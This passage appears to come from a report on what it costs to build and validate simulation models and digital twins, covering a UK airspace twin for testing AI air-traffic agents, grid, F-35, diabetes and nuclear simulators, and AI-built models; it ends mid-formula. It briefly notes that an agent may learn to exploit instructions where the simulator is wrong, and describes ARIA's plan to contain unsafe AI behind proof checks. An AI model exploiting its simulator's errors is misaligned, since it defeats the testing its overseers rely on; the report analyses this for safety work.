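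For each aircraft type, the developers used recorded flights to estimate how the α values vary together. The program draws a random set of values for each simulated aircraft and solves the equation to get its path. Setting every α to zero gives a single best prediction. The equation keeps the results physically plausible, which a purely learned model might not do. The twin also draws cruising speeds from past records, but neither Pepper and colleagues nor the project's assurance paper describes a similar correction for turns.

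Other parts of the twin are much simpler. The simulated pilot follows instructions after a delay, although users can make it misunderstand one. An agent sends instructions as text and can send several at once, whereas a human controller has to speak to one pilot at a time and check that each repeats the instruction correctly. The twin doesn't support holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as one to fly at exactly that speed. Users have to set up radio failures and other emergencies by hand. Richard Cannon of NATS said in a 2025 CANSO interview, *Exploring the potential of AI*, that the team was adding bad weather.

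### Eleven claims about accuracy and fidelity

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out an assurance case for the twin, a structured argument that connects one overall claim to smaller claims and their evidence. The overall claim is that the twin has enough accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses of training and testing AI agents. In the paper, "accuracy" means closeness to recorded data, and "fidelity" means how complete, detailed and plausible the virtual airspace is. The argument has four parts and eleven claims.

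| Part | Claim | Evidence, reported or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | 1. The data are relevant and complete enough | Rules on which flights to include; checks for gaps in the radar record |
| | 2. The data are valid and accurate enough | Checks for duplicates, contradictions and mislabelled instructions |
| Virtual airspace | 3. It represents the recorded data properly | Software tests of each component |
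| | 4. It replays flights accurately | Errors in starting positions, wind, aircraft details and instructions |
| | 5. It generates realistic new scenarios | Tests of whether a language model follows requests; controllers' ratings |
| Predicted flights | 6. They match NATS's training simulator | Distances between the same aircraft in the two simulators |
| | 7. The single best prediction matches real flights | Errors compared with BADA's |
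| | 8. The spread of predictions matches real flights | Statistical distances between simulated and recorded flights |
| AI agents | 9. Messages between twin and agent arrive intact and on time | Tests for delays and for lost or duplicated messages |
| | 10. The twin can measure how well agents perform | Measures of separation, fuel use and compliance with agreements between sectors |
| | 11. Agents can explain their plans | Displays of each plan for controllers to judge |

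Each part takes the previous part's output as correct, which helps the team trace an error to its source. For example, NATS's records sometimes show "descend now" when the controller said "descend when ready". A simulated aircraft would then descend too early even if the flight model were perfect. Checking the original radio recordings would take too long, so the team uses radar data to measure how long the pilot waited and relabels the instruction accordingly.

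Keane and colleagues say they do not yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use. For most of the claims, they describe what evidence to collect. They report detailed results for only two examples: whether the language model GPT-5 can write traffic scenarios to order, and the spread of simulated Boeing 737-800 descents. They set no pass mark for the descents, and for now rely on whether the distributions look alike and whether new versions of the model do better than old ones.

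They also leave safety out of the case. Using the twin in live operations would require stricter limits on error and a deliberate search for failures. Aviation regulators have published no detailed standards for a twin with machine-learned parts, whereas the F-35 simulator at least had an authority that could accredit it.

### How closely the simulated flights match

Pepper and colleagues tested the single best prediction on one week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in airspeed was 16.8 knots, 27% lower than BADA's 23.0, and the average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, 44% lower than BADA's 1,009. These improvements are large, but an error of 566 feet a minute for two minutes would still put the predicted altitude off by more than the required vertical separation. The test may also overstate the twin's accuracy, because the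 developers trained the model on flights from July to September 2019, which may include some of the flights in the test.

The test of the spread compared how long simulated and real 737-800s took to finish descending, using flights held back from training. The share of aircraft that had finished by any given time differed between the two groups by at most about 16 percentage points. When the simulated and real descents are each ranked from quickest to slowest and paired by rank, their times differ by an average of 32 seconds. This may be good enough for training, since an agent mainly has to learn that descents vary. A safety guarantee would depend on the most extreme descents, and these measures give little information about them.

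The twin copies NATS's training simulator much more accurately. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) replayed 46 runs of three exam exercises, giving the simulated aircraft the instructions that human trainees had given. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less, and the average vertical error was at most 37 feet. In the worst exercise, nearly 8% of aircraft were outside the instructors' suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, and the team checked these cases by hand. Such close agreement is easier to reach with the training simulator because the project had its code and every aircraft in it behaves predictably. The agreement is evidence that the twin reproduces the exam, but not real aircraft.

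### Agents in the trainee controllers' exam

New controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues spent a year adapting this course for AI agents and held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide what to include. Agents can practise on the course exercises, but the developers keep the exam exercises hidden. In the exam, an instructor watches three half-hour runs and writes a report on each, and a separate assessor decides the final grades.

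Human trainees must also communicate well by radio and show qualities such as resilience after mistakes. The agents' exam leaves these out and covers the four areas below. The agent Hawk follows rules its developers wrote after interviewing experts, while Falcon searches for efficient routes that meet given constraints.

| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
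| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A candidate has to be satisfactory in every area, so neither agent passed. Hawk improved because the reports were specific enough to act on. In January it sent three aircraft out of the sector at the wrong height. Its developers changed the rules, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed height. Cannon blamed one agent's January failure partly on computing speed, because the team had to limit how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam.

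Neither agent let aircraft get too close together. Both failed on safety because instructors expect a controller to ensure separation. This means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more and the wind or a pilot's response is not as expected. For example, a controller can clear an aircraft to climb only to 1,000 feet below another, rather than rely on a prediction that it will pass in time. The assessor noted six failures by Hawk to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction. Both agents would have received a perfect score on a measure that counted only actual losses of separation.

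Checking that instructors could grade agents consistently also took work. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, for a total of at least 66 hours of watching. The correlation between their scores averaged 0.59, where 1 would mean they ranked the runs identically. The instructors graded agents about as consistently as they graded trainees.

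These exams used the copy of the college simulator, not the probabilistic model of London's traffic. The grades therefore show how well the agents control aircraft that behave predictably. The case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes another Bluebird agent, which learns by trial and error, as still being researched in simulation.

### The plan for live shadow trials

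In 2021 the partners hoped to have an AI system control a section of real airspace in live trials. Aerospace America later described a more modest plan for 2026, a shadow trial in which the agent receives live information about real traffic but sends instructions only to aircraft in the twin. Researchers then compare its performance with that of the human controllers on duty. Data can flow only out of the operations room, so the agent cannot affect a real flight.

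The team has already run a rehearsal with recorded traffic, in which an agent controlled one sector over London while human controllers handled the sector above and then commented on the agent's work. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues wrote that the project had recently gained access to live data but was still developing the twin's ability to use it. They listed the shadow trial as an aim. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) reports two prizes for the project and mentions no live trial.

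### Situations that only the agent creates

A recorded flight shows what happened after a human controller's instructions. If an agent turns an aircraft left where the human told it to climb, the recording doesn't show how the real aircraft would have responded. Each later instruction takes the simulation further from that day's traffic.

Much of this novelty is harmless because the flight model treats each aircraft separately, and a 737 descends in much the same way whatever nearby aircraft are doing. The twin can therefore simulate a new arrangement of ordinary climbs and turns about as accurately as an old one.

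Unusual instructions are a bigger problem. Pepper and colleagues attribute the variation between descents mainly to airspace and airline procedures, so the learned drag correction partly reflects how London's controllers usually bring aircraft down. An agent that started descents much earlier, or at speeds that humans rarely choose, would rely on the correction in conditions for which the developers had little data.

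A low average error on past traffic can hide this weakness. Suppose the twin's position error is 0.2 nautical miles after ordinary instructions and 3 nautical miles after an unusual one. If human controllers give the unusual instruction once in a thousand times, the average error is 0.203 nautical miles, and the twin appears accurate. If the agent gives it once in ten times, the average rises to 0.48, and one in ten predictions is wrong by more than half the required separation. The agent may even learn to favor the instructions for which the twin is wrong, as with algorithms that learn insulin doses in a simulator.

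The surrounding traffic causes another error. Replayed aircraft keep to their recorded tracks even if the agent sends a simulated one into their path, whereas a real controller in the next sector would move them. The twin solves this problem by letting human controllers run neighbouring sectors during a test. This takes up their time, and the test can run no faster than they can work.

Keane and colleagues propose defining the conditions that the data cover and warning the agent when traffic moves outside them, so that in live operations it could hand back control. Defining these conditions is practical for single aircraft but much harder for a whole sector. Describing ten aircraft by position, height, speed and heading takes 50 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into just three bands gives about 7 × 10²³ combinations, so 20 million flights would leave almost all of them empty. Grouping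 similar situations would reduce the number of combinations, but someone would have to show that the differences within each group did not matter.

Keane and colleagues also assume that they can assure the twin separately from each agent, though they acknowledge that the two together might behave in ways that neither assessment would predict. Scenarios written by GPT-5 can expose agents to rare traffic arrangements, but the reported tests check only whether a scenario matches the request, not whether real aircraft would respond to the agent as the simulated ones do.

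A shadow trial would not settle this either. Once the agent and the human controller give different instructions, the simulated and real aircraft follow different paths, and comparing them no longer shows whether the simulated aircraft is behaving correctly. To check that directly, a controller would have to give the agent's instructions to real pilots, and a regulator would probably want evidence from the twin before allowing that.

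## What the costs are and what drives them

Prices in the seven cases range from about $20,000, for a small company's factory application, to hundreds of millions of dollars, for the F-35 simulator. The US government has not published a total for the simulator. DCS Corp, a defence contractor, calls it a "$400M" facility, a round number that presumably includes the cockpits and projection domes as well as the models.

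In the table, an asterisk marks a sum that covers much more than the model. The last column uses the scale from Dalrymple and colleagues, on which Level 3 means experts have fully audited the model.

| Case | Build cost | Validation effort | Upkeep | Context of use | Known failures | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | No public figure | Plant tests every five years in the western US; replays of real disturbances | Yearly update of the shared model | Limits on power flow; connecting new plants | Stable simulation of the 1996 break-up; ten large inverter events | 3 for the network, lower for many plants |
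| Aircraft engines | $10 billion* for one engine programme | More than 250 tests so far for the open fan | Sensor readings after flights | Design, maintenance planning, milder certification cases | Overestimated life of some Pratt & Whitney disks | 3 |
| F-35 simulator | $400 million* | Almost four years | About 26 months for the first major update | 64 test missions | 65 deficiencies still open when the trials began | 3 for the aircraft, lower for opponents |
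| Factories | $20,000–90,000 per application; up to $720,000 for a building | Counting parts for a few weeks | After every change to the line | Output forecasts; testing control software | Models that are out of date after a change | 3, for narrow questions |
| Diabetes simulator | No public figure | 96 after-meal records, later 141 records of about 20 hours | New versions in 2013 and 2018 | Replacing animal trials before supervised human trials | 19 low-glucose episodes where patients had 37 | 3 |
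| Cells | At most 22 person-years for the first whole-cell model; perhaps a month of runs for a bioreactor twin | Gene-removal data and 12 laboratory strains for the whole cell | New parts for new questions; new constants for each cell line | Research; feeding schedules in bioreactors | Wrong about one gene in five | Below 3 for whole cells, 3 for bioreactors |
| UK airspace | £13.75–15 million* | Eleven claims, with detailed results for two examples | No public figure | Training and testing AI agents, but not live control | Average error of 566 feet a minute in one type's descents | 3 for the physics, with a learned correction |

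These figures support only rough comparisons. The sums with asterisks overstate the cost of the models, while the 22 person-years leave out the experiments that supplied the data. A hundredfold difference between two rows is probably meaningful, but a twofold difference isn't. No case reaches Level 4, which requires a formal proof.

### Where validation cost more than building

In the F-35 case, building and validation each took about four years, though they overlapped. Nobody has published how the money was split between them. For the first whole-cell model, building clearly took more work than validation. Collecting the data alone took two years, whereas the gene-removal runs needed about 25 days of computing. Factories also spend more on building than on validation, because they already count the parts they make.

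For power grids, validating a plant's model could easily cost more than building it if the plant runs for 30 years. An engineer builds the model once, but the western US rules require about six rounds of tests over that time.

For engines, the diabetes simulator and UK airspace, it is unclear how the cost divides between building the simulator and showing that it can be trusted, partly because the same measurements can serve both purposes. For example, the glucose tracer studies set the diabetes simulator's parameters, so an accountant would count them as a building cost, but they are also one of the main reasons to believe the simulator.

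Low spending on validation can mean either that a model is easy to check or that nobody has checked it thoroughly. For example, a factory can get good evidence about its output forecast by counting its parts for a month. The whole-cell team grew only 12 altered strains, a reasonable number for research but far too few for a safety case.

### Components and access to measurements

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of six possible causes of cost, especially because the F-35 simulator scores badly on nearly all six. Comparing pairs of cases is more informative than ranking all seven.

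The number of distinct components affects how much data a team has to collect. The *E. coli* model has about ten times as many parameters as the first whole-cell model, and its developers had to review thousands of papers. But a small model can also need expensive data, as the diabetes simulator's tracer studies show.

The cost of validating models depends more on how much the solar farms differ than on how many there are. Planners need to check each farm because settings vary in practice. If 1,000 farms had the same equipment and settings, one validated model could represent them all.

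Access to measurements is the cost driver that best fits these cases. The cheapest models describe factories and bioreactors, whose owners can take measurements whenever they like. Models cost more, or are trusted less, when modelers can't measure something important, such as the flow of glucose from the liver, the function of an unknown gene or the range of a foreign radar. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. A power plant's owner may hold the settings that a planner needs, and licensing problems with Lockheed Martin slowed the F-35 simulator's upgrades. A regulation or a better contract could solve such problems for much less than a new instrument would cost.

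Even abundant measurements may cover the wrong conditions. The UK airspace project's flight records, for example, contain little evidence about instructions that only an AI agent would give.

### Change, people and opponents

How fast the real system changes mainly affects upkeep, and the time needed to revalidate the model matters just as much. If the system changes every C months and revalidation takes R months, the model is both current and validated for

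1 − R/C

of the time, or never if R is at least as long as C. For a production line that changes every 26 weeks and takes two weeks to recheck, the result is 92%. The F-35 programme once planned new aircraft software every six months, but the simulator's first major update was due to take about 26 months. At those rates the simulator would never catch up.

Delays in validating one version also delay the next. DOT&E reported in its 2023 review that the slow accreditation of the first F-35 simulator had held up preparations for testing later upgrades. The team then had to update the models of the aircraft, its surroundings, both sides' weapons and the enemy's ground defences, while correcting the 65 old deficiencies. In its 2025 review, DOT&E called it "unacceptable" that the programme had ordered only one delivery of the aircraft model beyond the next release.

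Human metabolism hardly changes, so the diabetes simulator could go five years without a new version. Factories change much faster, but their models remain affordable because new measurements are cheap. Keeping a model current is therefore most expensive when the system it represents changes quickly and is hard to measure.

Including people in a simulation adds little cost if their behaviour doesn't depend on what the AI system does. Factory modellers use past repair times to represent repair crews. For the glucose sensor decision, a computer could run through a fixed list of patients' habits. Costs rise when people react to the system, as when the airspace team has to bring in human controllers to make neighbouring traffic respond to an agent.

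Opponents are a different problem, because no amount of spending on test flights would show what an enemy commander will do.

### Severity and breadth of use

A model should get more validation when its errors could have severe consequences, and sometimes it does. The F-35 simulator's results would count towards a production decision, so Smith listed "unprecedented levels of overall validation" among the demands on it. The FDA also asks for more evidence when a wrong model could do more harm.

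Power grids are the exception to the pattern that more severe failures lead to more spending. A blackout can affect 50 million people, yet in NERC's survey only 27% of the low-voltage thresholds that plants reported matched the shared model. The organisation that has to pay to correct a wrong setting is often not the one that suffers from it. Severity seems to increase spending mainly when an authority can withhold something the developer wants. The FDA could refuse to allow a human trial and DOT&E could refuse to approve a test, but NERC couldn't penalise owners for ignoring its 2025 alert.

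Using a simulator to answer more questions also requires more evidence. Extending the diabetes simulator from one meal to a whole day took a new tracer study. The F-35 simulator is now also used for training, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE* reports that it can run up to 12 missions a day. Pilots can practise tactics in it but still need time in a real aircraft, because it doesn't reproduce live-flight performance training.

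Having more users, by contrast, lowers the cost per user. By 2014, 32 academic groups had used the diabetes simulator for much the same purpose, so each new group needed little or no new validation. A model is likely to be better value when hundreds of developers use it for one question than when a single developer uses it for hundreds.

### Three hundred years without a failure

A safety guarantee would require much stronger evidence than any of the seven models has. The bound used for the water tank, (1 − ε)ⁿ, shows how much, where ε is the chance that the model is wrong at any one step and n is the number of steps. Suppose an AI system acts once an hour for a year, which is 8,760 steps, and its developer wants 99% assurance. Then

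(1 − ε)⁸⁷⁶⁰ = 0.99,

which gives an ε of about 1.1 in a million.

To establish that figure by observation alone, the developer would have to watch the model run for N hours without a failure. If the true failure rate were ε per hour, the chance of no failures in N hours would be (1 − ε)ᴺ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, so N is about 3/ε. This comes to 2.6 million hours, or about 300 years.

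The water tank needed about the same observation time with one-minute steps, because step length makes almost no difference. If the permitted chance of failure over the whole period is δ, observation must last about 3/δ times as long as the period. That is 300 times as long for a δ of 1%, and 3,000 times as long for a δ of 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that every hour carries the same risk, that failures are independent, and that observers would notice any failure but see none. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 470 years. Conditions during the observation must also match those in use. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. One could conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The confidence in that conclusion is about 63%, and reaching 95% would take three million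 miles. They add that the conclusion might no longer hold if human drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them.

Observing many copies at once saves time, as with the hundred water tanks, but it can miss a fault that appears only after years of use.

Physical theory can save much more. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Theory lets engineers learn from tests that are quicker or harsher than normal use. If the exponent in the crack-growth formula for engine disks is 3, doubling the stress makes a crack of a given size grow eight times as fast. A laboratory can then reproduce eight years of crack growth in one, provided the formula still holds at the higher stress.

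Theory can also justify a margin. If a model's errors follow a normal distribution, engineers can estimate their standard deviation from perhaps a thousand measurements. If they then allow for errors of up to 4.9 standard deviations in either direction, fewer than one error in a million will be larger. But if the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has thicker tails, about one in a thousand will be larger. The measurements might rule out a Laplace distribution, but they can't rule out every distribution with rare large errors, so engineers also need a physical reason to believe that large errors are as rare as they assume.

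Testing components separately helps when one can back up another. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, both fail at once at a rate of at most 1/n². For a combined rate of 1.1 in a million, each component needs a rate of only about one in a thousand. Showing this takes about 2,800 hours, or four months, of testing per component. However, if just 1% of a component's failures also disable the other, the combined rate is about ten times too high. If a model has no backups and needs all 1,000 of its components to be right, each is allowed only a thousandth of the total permitted error, and testing them separately is harder than testing the whole model.

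A system that operates for a shorter period needs proportionally less observation. In the plan that Kolly and Segerie describe, a high-level AI policy might run for a week before it has to stop, and the narrower agents under it for a minute. By the same arithmetic, 99% assurance for one week takes about six years of observation instead of 300. But a system that restarts every week with the same 1% risk has only a 59% chance of getting through a year without a failure. The shorter observation is therefore enough only if the work ends after a week, or if people use each stop to measure the system again and correct the model, as bioreactor staff do when they count the cells.

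### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States stopped full nuclear tests in 1992, after more than 1,000 of them, and now relies on simulation, old test data and smaller experiments to judge whether its warheads would work. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $850 million for simulation in fiscal 2025 and $866 million in 2026, plus a separate $115 million for AI. One supercomputer, El Capitan, cost $620 million. Assessment Science, the programme that supplies much of the experimental data, received more than simulation in both years, at $936 million and $976 million. Its experiments stop short of a nuclear explosion, so the department is also paying for better ways to approach the conditions inside one. An X-ray source and detector for experiments with plutonium will cost $2.4 billion. The department would spend a further $700 million to raise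 the energy of a fusion laser by 18%, because many of the largest uncertainties concern conditions that only underground tests used to create. For 2027 it requested $910 million for simulation and $1.5 billion for Assessment Science. However, the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports that a House committee proposed 17% less than requested for the nuclear agency as a whole. This is the clearest case in which measurement costs more than simulation, although some of the experiments help to build the models as well as validate them.

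### How many models one collider would buy

The Large Hadron Collider cost roughly $5 billion, and Dalrymple believed that a formal model of the world would cost less. The table shows what such a model would cost if it consisted of 100 or 1,000 separate systems, each as expensive as one of the cases. The numbers of systems are guesses, and the whole-cell cost assumes $150,000 per person-year.

| Price of each system | 100 systems | 1,000 systems |
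|---|---|---|
| $3.3 million, as for the first whole-cell model | $0.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $20 million, as for the UK airspace project | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| $400 million, as for the F-35 simulator | $40 billion | $400 billion |

The six results range from less than a tenth of the cost of a collider to 80 times that cost. Three are below $5 billion, so the claim isn't absurd. But those three are based on the costs of a cell model whose predictions are wrong for one gene in five and an airspace model whose developers don't yet claim to have assured it for its intended use.

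The table also leaves out the work of joining the models. One hundred systems form 4,950 pairs, and if one pair in 20 interacts, modellers have about 250 connections to check. At the same rate, 1,000 systems would have about 25,000 connections. Problems at such connections helped cause the Iberian blackout and were a major concern in validating the F-35 simulator.

Upkeep is missing too. At the 2026 rate, US spending on nuclear weapons simulation would match the price of a collider in less than six years, or less than three if experiments are included. That spending supports a stockpile with seven main families of warhead. Few other systems would cost as much, because weapons work is unusually secretive and demanding, but the example shows how quickly the cost of a permanent programme can exceed a one-off budget.

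Some savings are also likely. Models can share software, and a model of human metabolism can serve many countries. Kolly and Segerie argue that developers could leave out advanced physics, because an AI system that had passed the safety check would be too cautious to interfere with experiments at CERN. Their world model would still start at quantum chemistry, which takes a lot of computation to simulate. A commenter with years of experience in the field wrote under their post that simulating how atomic nuclei move in a cube one nanometre across takes days on hundreds of processor cores. In reply to a similar objection, another commenter said that Dalrymple wanted a very coarse projection of the world, not a full simulation.

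The collider figure is probably too low by a factor of ten or more for a validated model of everything from chemistry to society, unless AI makes the work much cheaper or a very coarse model is enough. Dalrymple's aims have since narrowed. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a summary of a 2026 interview, reports that Dalrymple no longer assumes the world will coordinate on safe AI. The engineering plan is now to contain an unsafe AI system and accept only products that come with proofs, such as software or small single-purpose neural networks. A proof about software may need little more than a model of the computer it runs on. A proof about a network that controls a physical machine would still need a validated model of that machine, but not of the other 999 systems.

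## How far AI lowers the cost of building and checking models

By November 2026, an AI agent could build a working model of a small production line in about two minutes, for about a dollar. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) measured this in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*. They note that in 2025 a panel of simulation researchers had predicted this ability was one to two decades away. AI has mostly sped up reading papers, writing code and fitting parameters, but a trusted model also needs measurements. If every part of modelling became as cheap as building the production-line model, a collider's budget could pay for a great many models.

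### How much time AI saves

DARPA's *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Development of Scientific Models* (2021) reports on an 18-month project in which the US defence research agency tried to automate scientific modelling. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested AI on the literature reviews that supply epidemic models with their parameters. The table compares their results with those for factory models.

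| Task | People | AI | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the literature on one disease | 385 hours | 20 hours | Estimated human time |
| Building a small factory model | 12–14.5 minutes | About 1.5 minutes | Two researchers timed themselves on two tasks |
| Building and studying a model of a welding workshop | About two weeks | 11 minutes to 3 hours | Researchers' estimate of human time |
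| Extending an epidemic model | No figure | 50 times faster | One model |
| Creating a model in another field | No figure | 8 times faster | One model |

Most of these baselines are weak. The workshop's two weeks included data analysis, whereas the agent received the data ready-made in a 2,400-word specification that the researchers had refined. DARPA's figures come from the project's manager, and DARPA published them while promoting a larger successor, ASKEM. *EpidemIQs* (2025), which automates whole epidemic studies, estimates the equivalent human work at 38.4 hours by adding up standard task lengths rather than timing epidemiologists. Even so, a tenfold reduction in the time spent on reading and coding seems plausible.

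Errors reduce the value of this speed. In the literature test, five AI models extracted data from papers that experts had already reviewed. Their results were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of right values that the model found. No model averaged more than 0.67, and none reached 0.60 for parameters such as a disease's incubation period. If the two shares are equal, an F1 of 0.60 means that two in five extracted values are wrong. The task is difficult partly because papers report the same quantity for different ages, places and degrees of illness, so a number is useless without that context.

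Missing papers may do more harm than wrong numbers because a reviewer can't see what was left out. One AI model, working alone, found 81% of the papers the experts had included. When people screened the abstracts first, it found 92%. The models in this test date from around the end of 2025, so newer ones probably do better.

At the same pace, AI could sort through the 12,000 papers behind the *E. coli* model in just over a day, though the contradictions between their measurements would remain.

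AI may also help with documentation. DARPA's *ASKEM* states that modellers often do not keep track of their assumptions and choices. According to Crouch's *Terarium Highlighted in Science* (2025), ASKEM's workbench, Terarium, rebuilds models from the equations in research papers and records every change to the code and the scientific assumptions. Crouch works for the company that makes Terarium and gives no figure for the time it saves.

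### Factory models that run but answer wrongly

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira set 18 modelling tasks, ranging from a single machine to two real production lines. They counted a model as valid if its output was within 5% of the output of a reference model they had written, with a wider margin for queues. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 93 of 108 attempts.

Of the 243 attempts in the main experiment, which included a second Claude model, six ran out of budget and 30 produced a simulation model that ran normally but gave wrong answers. In half of those 30, the agent made the same mistake. It stopped the machines during an operator's break but left the operator assigned to a half-finished part, so the simulation counted the break as work. In another task, the instructions said that demand had doubled, and all nine attempts doubled it again even though the starting model already included the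 increase.

An automatic check that each model would start and run caught none of these errors. The researchers then wrote eight stricter checks for problems such as parts vanishing or someone working at a stopped machine. These caught 16 of the 30 errors and raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 valid models. The researchers already knew which mistakes to look for, so the checks would probably do worse on new mistakes.

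Only the comparison with the reference models exposed every error. An expert can write a reference model of a textbook production line in 15 minutes, but a model of a system that nobody has modelled before can only be compared with the system itself. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) adds that two models can agree on overall performance even if one has the wrong sequence of events. *ABSClaw* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulated societies, where coding errors and incidental choices can change how the simulated people behave. It has the AI assemble programs from 26 ready-made operations, which leaves less room for coding errors but just as many ways to misread a request.

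### Searching for a better score

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, a Google system called ERA that uses AI to write hundreds of programs and keeps the best. A language model writes a program, a computer runs and scores it, and a search algorithm chooses which program to rewrite next. In one search for a method of combining data from single cells, the most important idea appeared at the 429th attempt.

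ERA also forecast US hospital admissions for COVID-19. For each period, it chose a model based on performance over the previous six weeks. Its average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast of the expert teams that report to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The comparison may favour ERA, because it was tested on past data as they stood on 1 May 2025, while the expert teams had to forecast live, sometimes from figures that hospitals later corrected.

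This kind of search needs a measure of success. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) makes the same point about another Google system, AlphaEvolve, which needs a human expert to define that measure in advance. Models of hospital admissions or factory output can be scored against new figures every week, but there are no such figures for scoring a model of an enemy commander.

Trying many models also weakens each test. Suppose a wrong model has a 1% chance of passing a validation test by luck. An agent that tries 500 wrong models will find about five that pass. To bring the chance of any false pass back to 1%, each wrong model's chance of passing has to be about 500 times lower. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that takes about three times as many measurements. A factory can collect the extra measurements, but a grid planner who has recordings of only one major break-up can't.

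Other systems add scientific rules to the search. Datta, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling*, have AI agents draw a diagram of how people move between groups, such as susceptible, infectious and recovered. Software rejects impossible diagrams before an agent writes any code, then fits the model to recorded infections and deaths. It also checks that

sum of the changes in all groups = 0,

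apart from deaths, so that simulated people don't appear or vanish. A model can pass this check and still be wrong about why a disease spreads. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents adjust the parameters of an industrial twin, but the evaluation is only qualitative.

### Weather forecasts learned from older models

AI can also replace a simulator. A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and water between them. A ten-day forecast can take hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of machines. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a neural network that takes the weather now and six hours ago and predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next one, and 40 steps produce a ten-day forecast in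 less than a minute on one machine. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional model on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of data from ERA5, a reanalysis of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. To produce ERA5, the centre used its physics-based model to fill the gaps between old readings from satellites, balloons and weather stations. GraphCast therefore learned partly from the kind of model it outperforms, and it normally needs a similar analysis of today's weather as its starting point. Its low running cost doesn't include the cost of the satellites or the decades of work on the physics.

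Weather models are also unusually easy to validate, because every forecast can be checked within days, but rare events are still a problem. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained another neural network, FourCastNet, on data with all the strong tropical cyclones removed, and it failed to forecast the strongest ones. It had some skill when its training data included strong storms from a different ocean. Physics-based equations still apply to a storm stronger than any on record, although the approximations used alongside them may not.

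A learned weather model and the learned cell models that failed to beat simple baselines are all trained black-box simulators, which is Level 1 on the scale from Dalrymple and colleagues. Much of the difference in their results comes from the data, because the weather model had a 39-year record to learn from and there is no comparable record of how every gene responds to every other.

Generative video models, which some companies also call world models, belong at Level 1 too. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it. Its developers trained it to produce convincing scenes, but a convincing picture of a water tank can show the wrong water level. The model has no variable for the level, so a specification that the water must stay below two metres has nothing to refer to. A second network could estimate the level from the picture, but its estimates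 would need validating too. Each video also shows only one possible future, while a verifier has to cover all of them. Such models may still be useful for training robots, or for suggesting situations that a better model should include.

### Why ARIA dropped an £18 million award

ARIA had set aside £18 million for machine-learning research to produce AI systems that could use the Safeguarded AI programme's mathematical tools, but it halted the search for a team in 2025, close to the application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading AI models had all exceeded expectations, so general-purpose models would probably gain many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. A dedicated machine-learning team now seemed much less valuable to Dalrymple, who had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select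 no team.

ARIA moved the money into the tools. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, published its second thesis, which gives another reason for the wider change of direction. International agreement to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

Under the thesis's plan, many AI agents would write formal models, specifications and proofs in a shared database, which could refuse any change that lacks a valid proof. Agents would also search for certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For a water tank, a certificate might be a function of the water level that can never increase, which proves that the level stays within bounds. People would help write the specifications, and would audit them and the assumptions. HASH leads the research on how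 people and agents should share this work. While a system is running, a monitor would compare new observations with the model, which might help an operator notice that leaves had blocked the tank's drain.

Cybersecurity comes first, partly because software gives faster feedback than physical systems and needs less modelling. Energy, transport and medical devices come later. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics and the climate, the thesis suggests that the aim of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". But consistency doesn't show that a model is correct, since the factory models that doubled demand twice were also consistent.

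ARIA's decision is good evidence that AI has become better at writing code and proofs. It is much weaker evidence about the cost of a validated model, because the progress that persuaded Dalrymple was in software research and development.

### What faster building saves on a whole project

If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the time that remains is

(1 − p) + p/s

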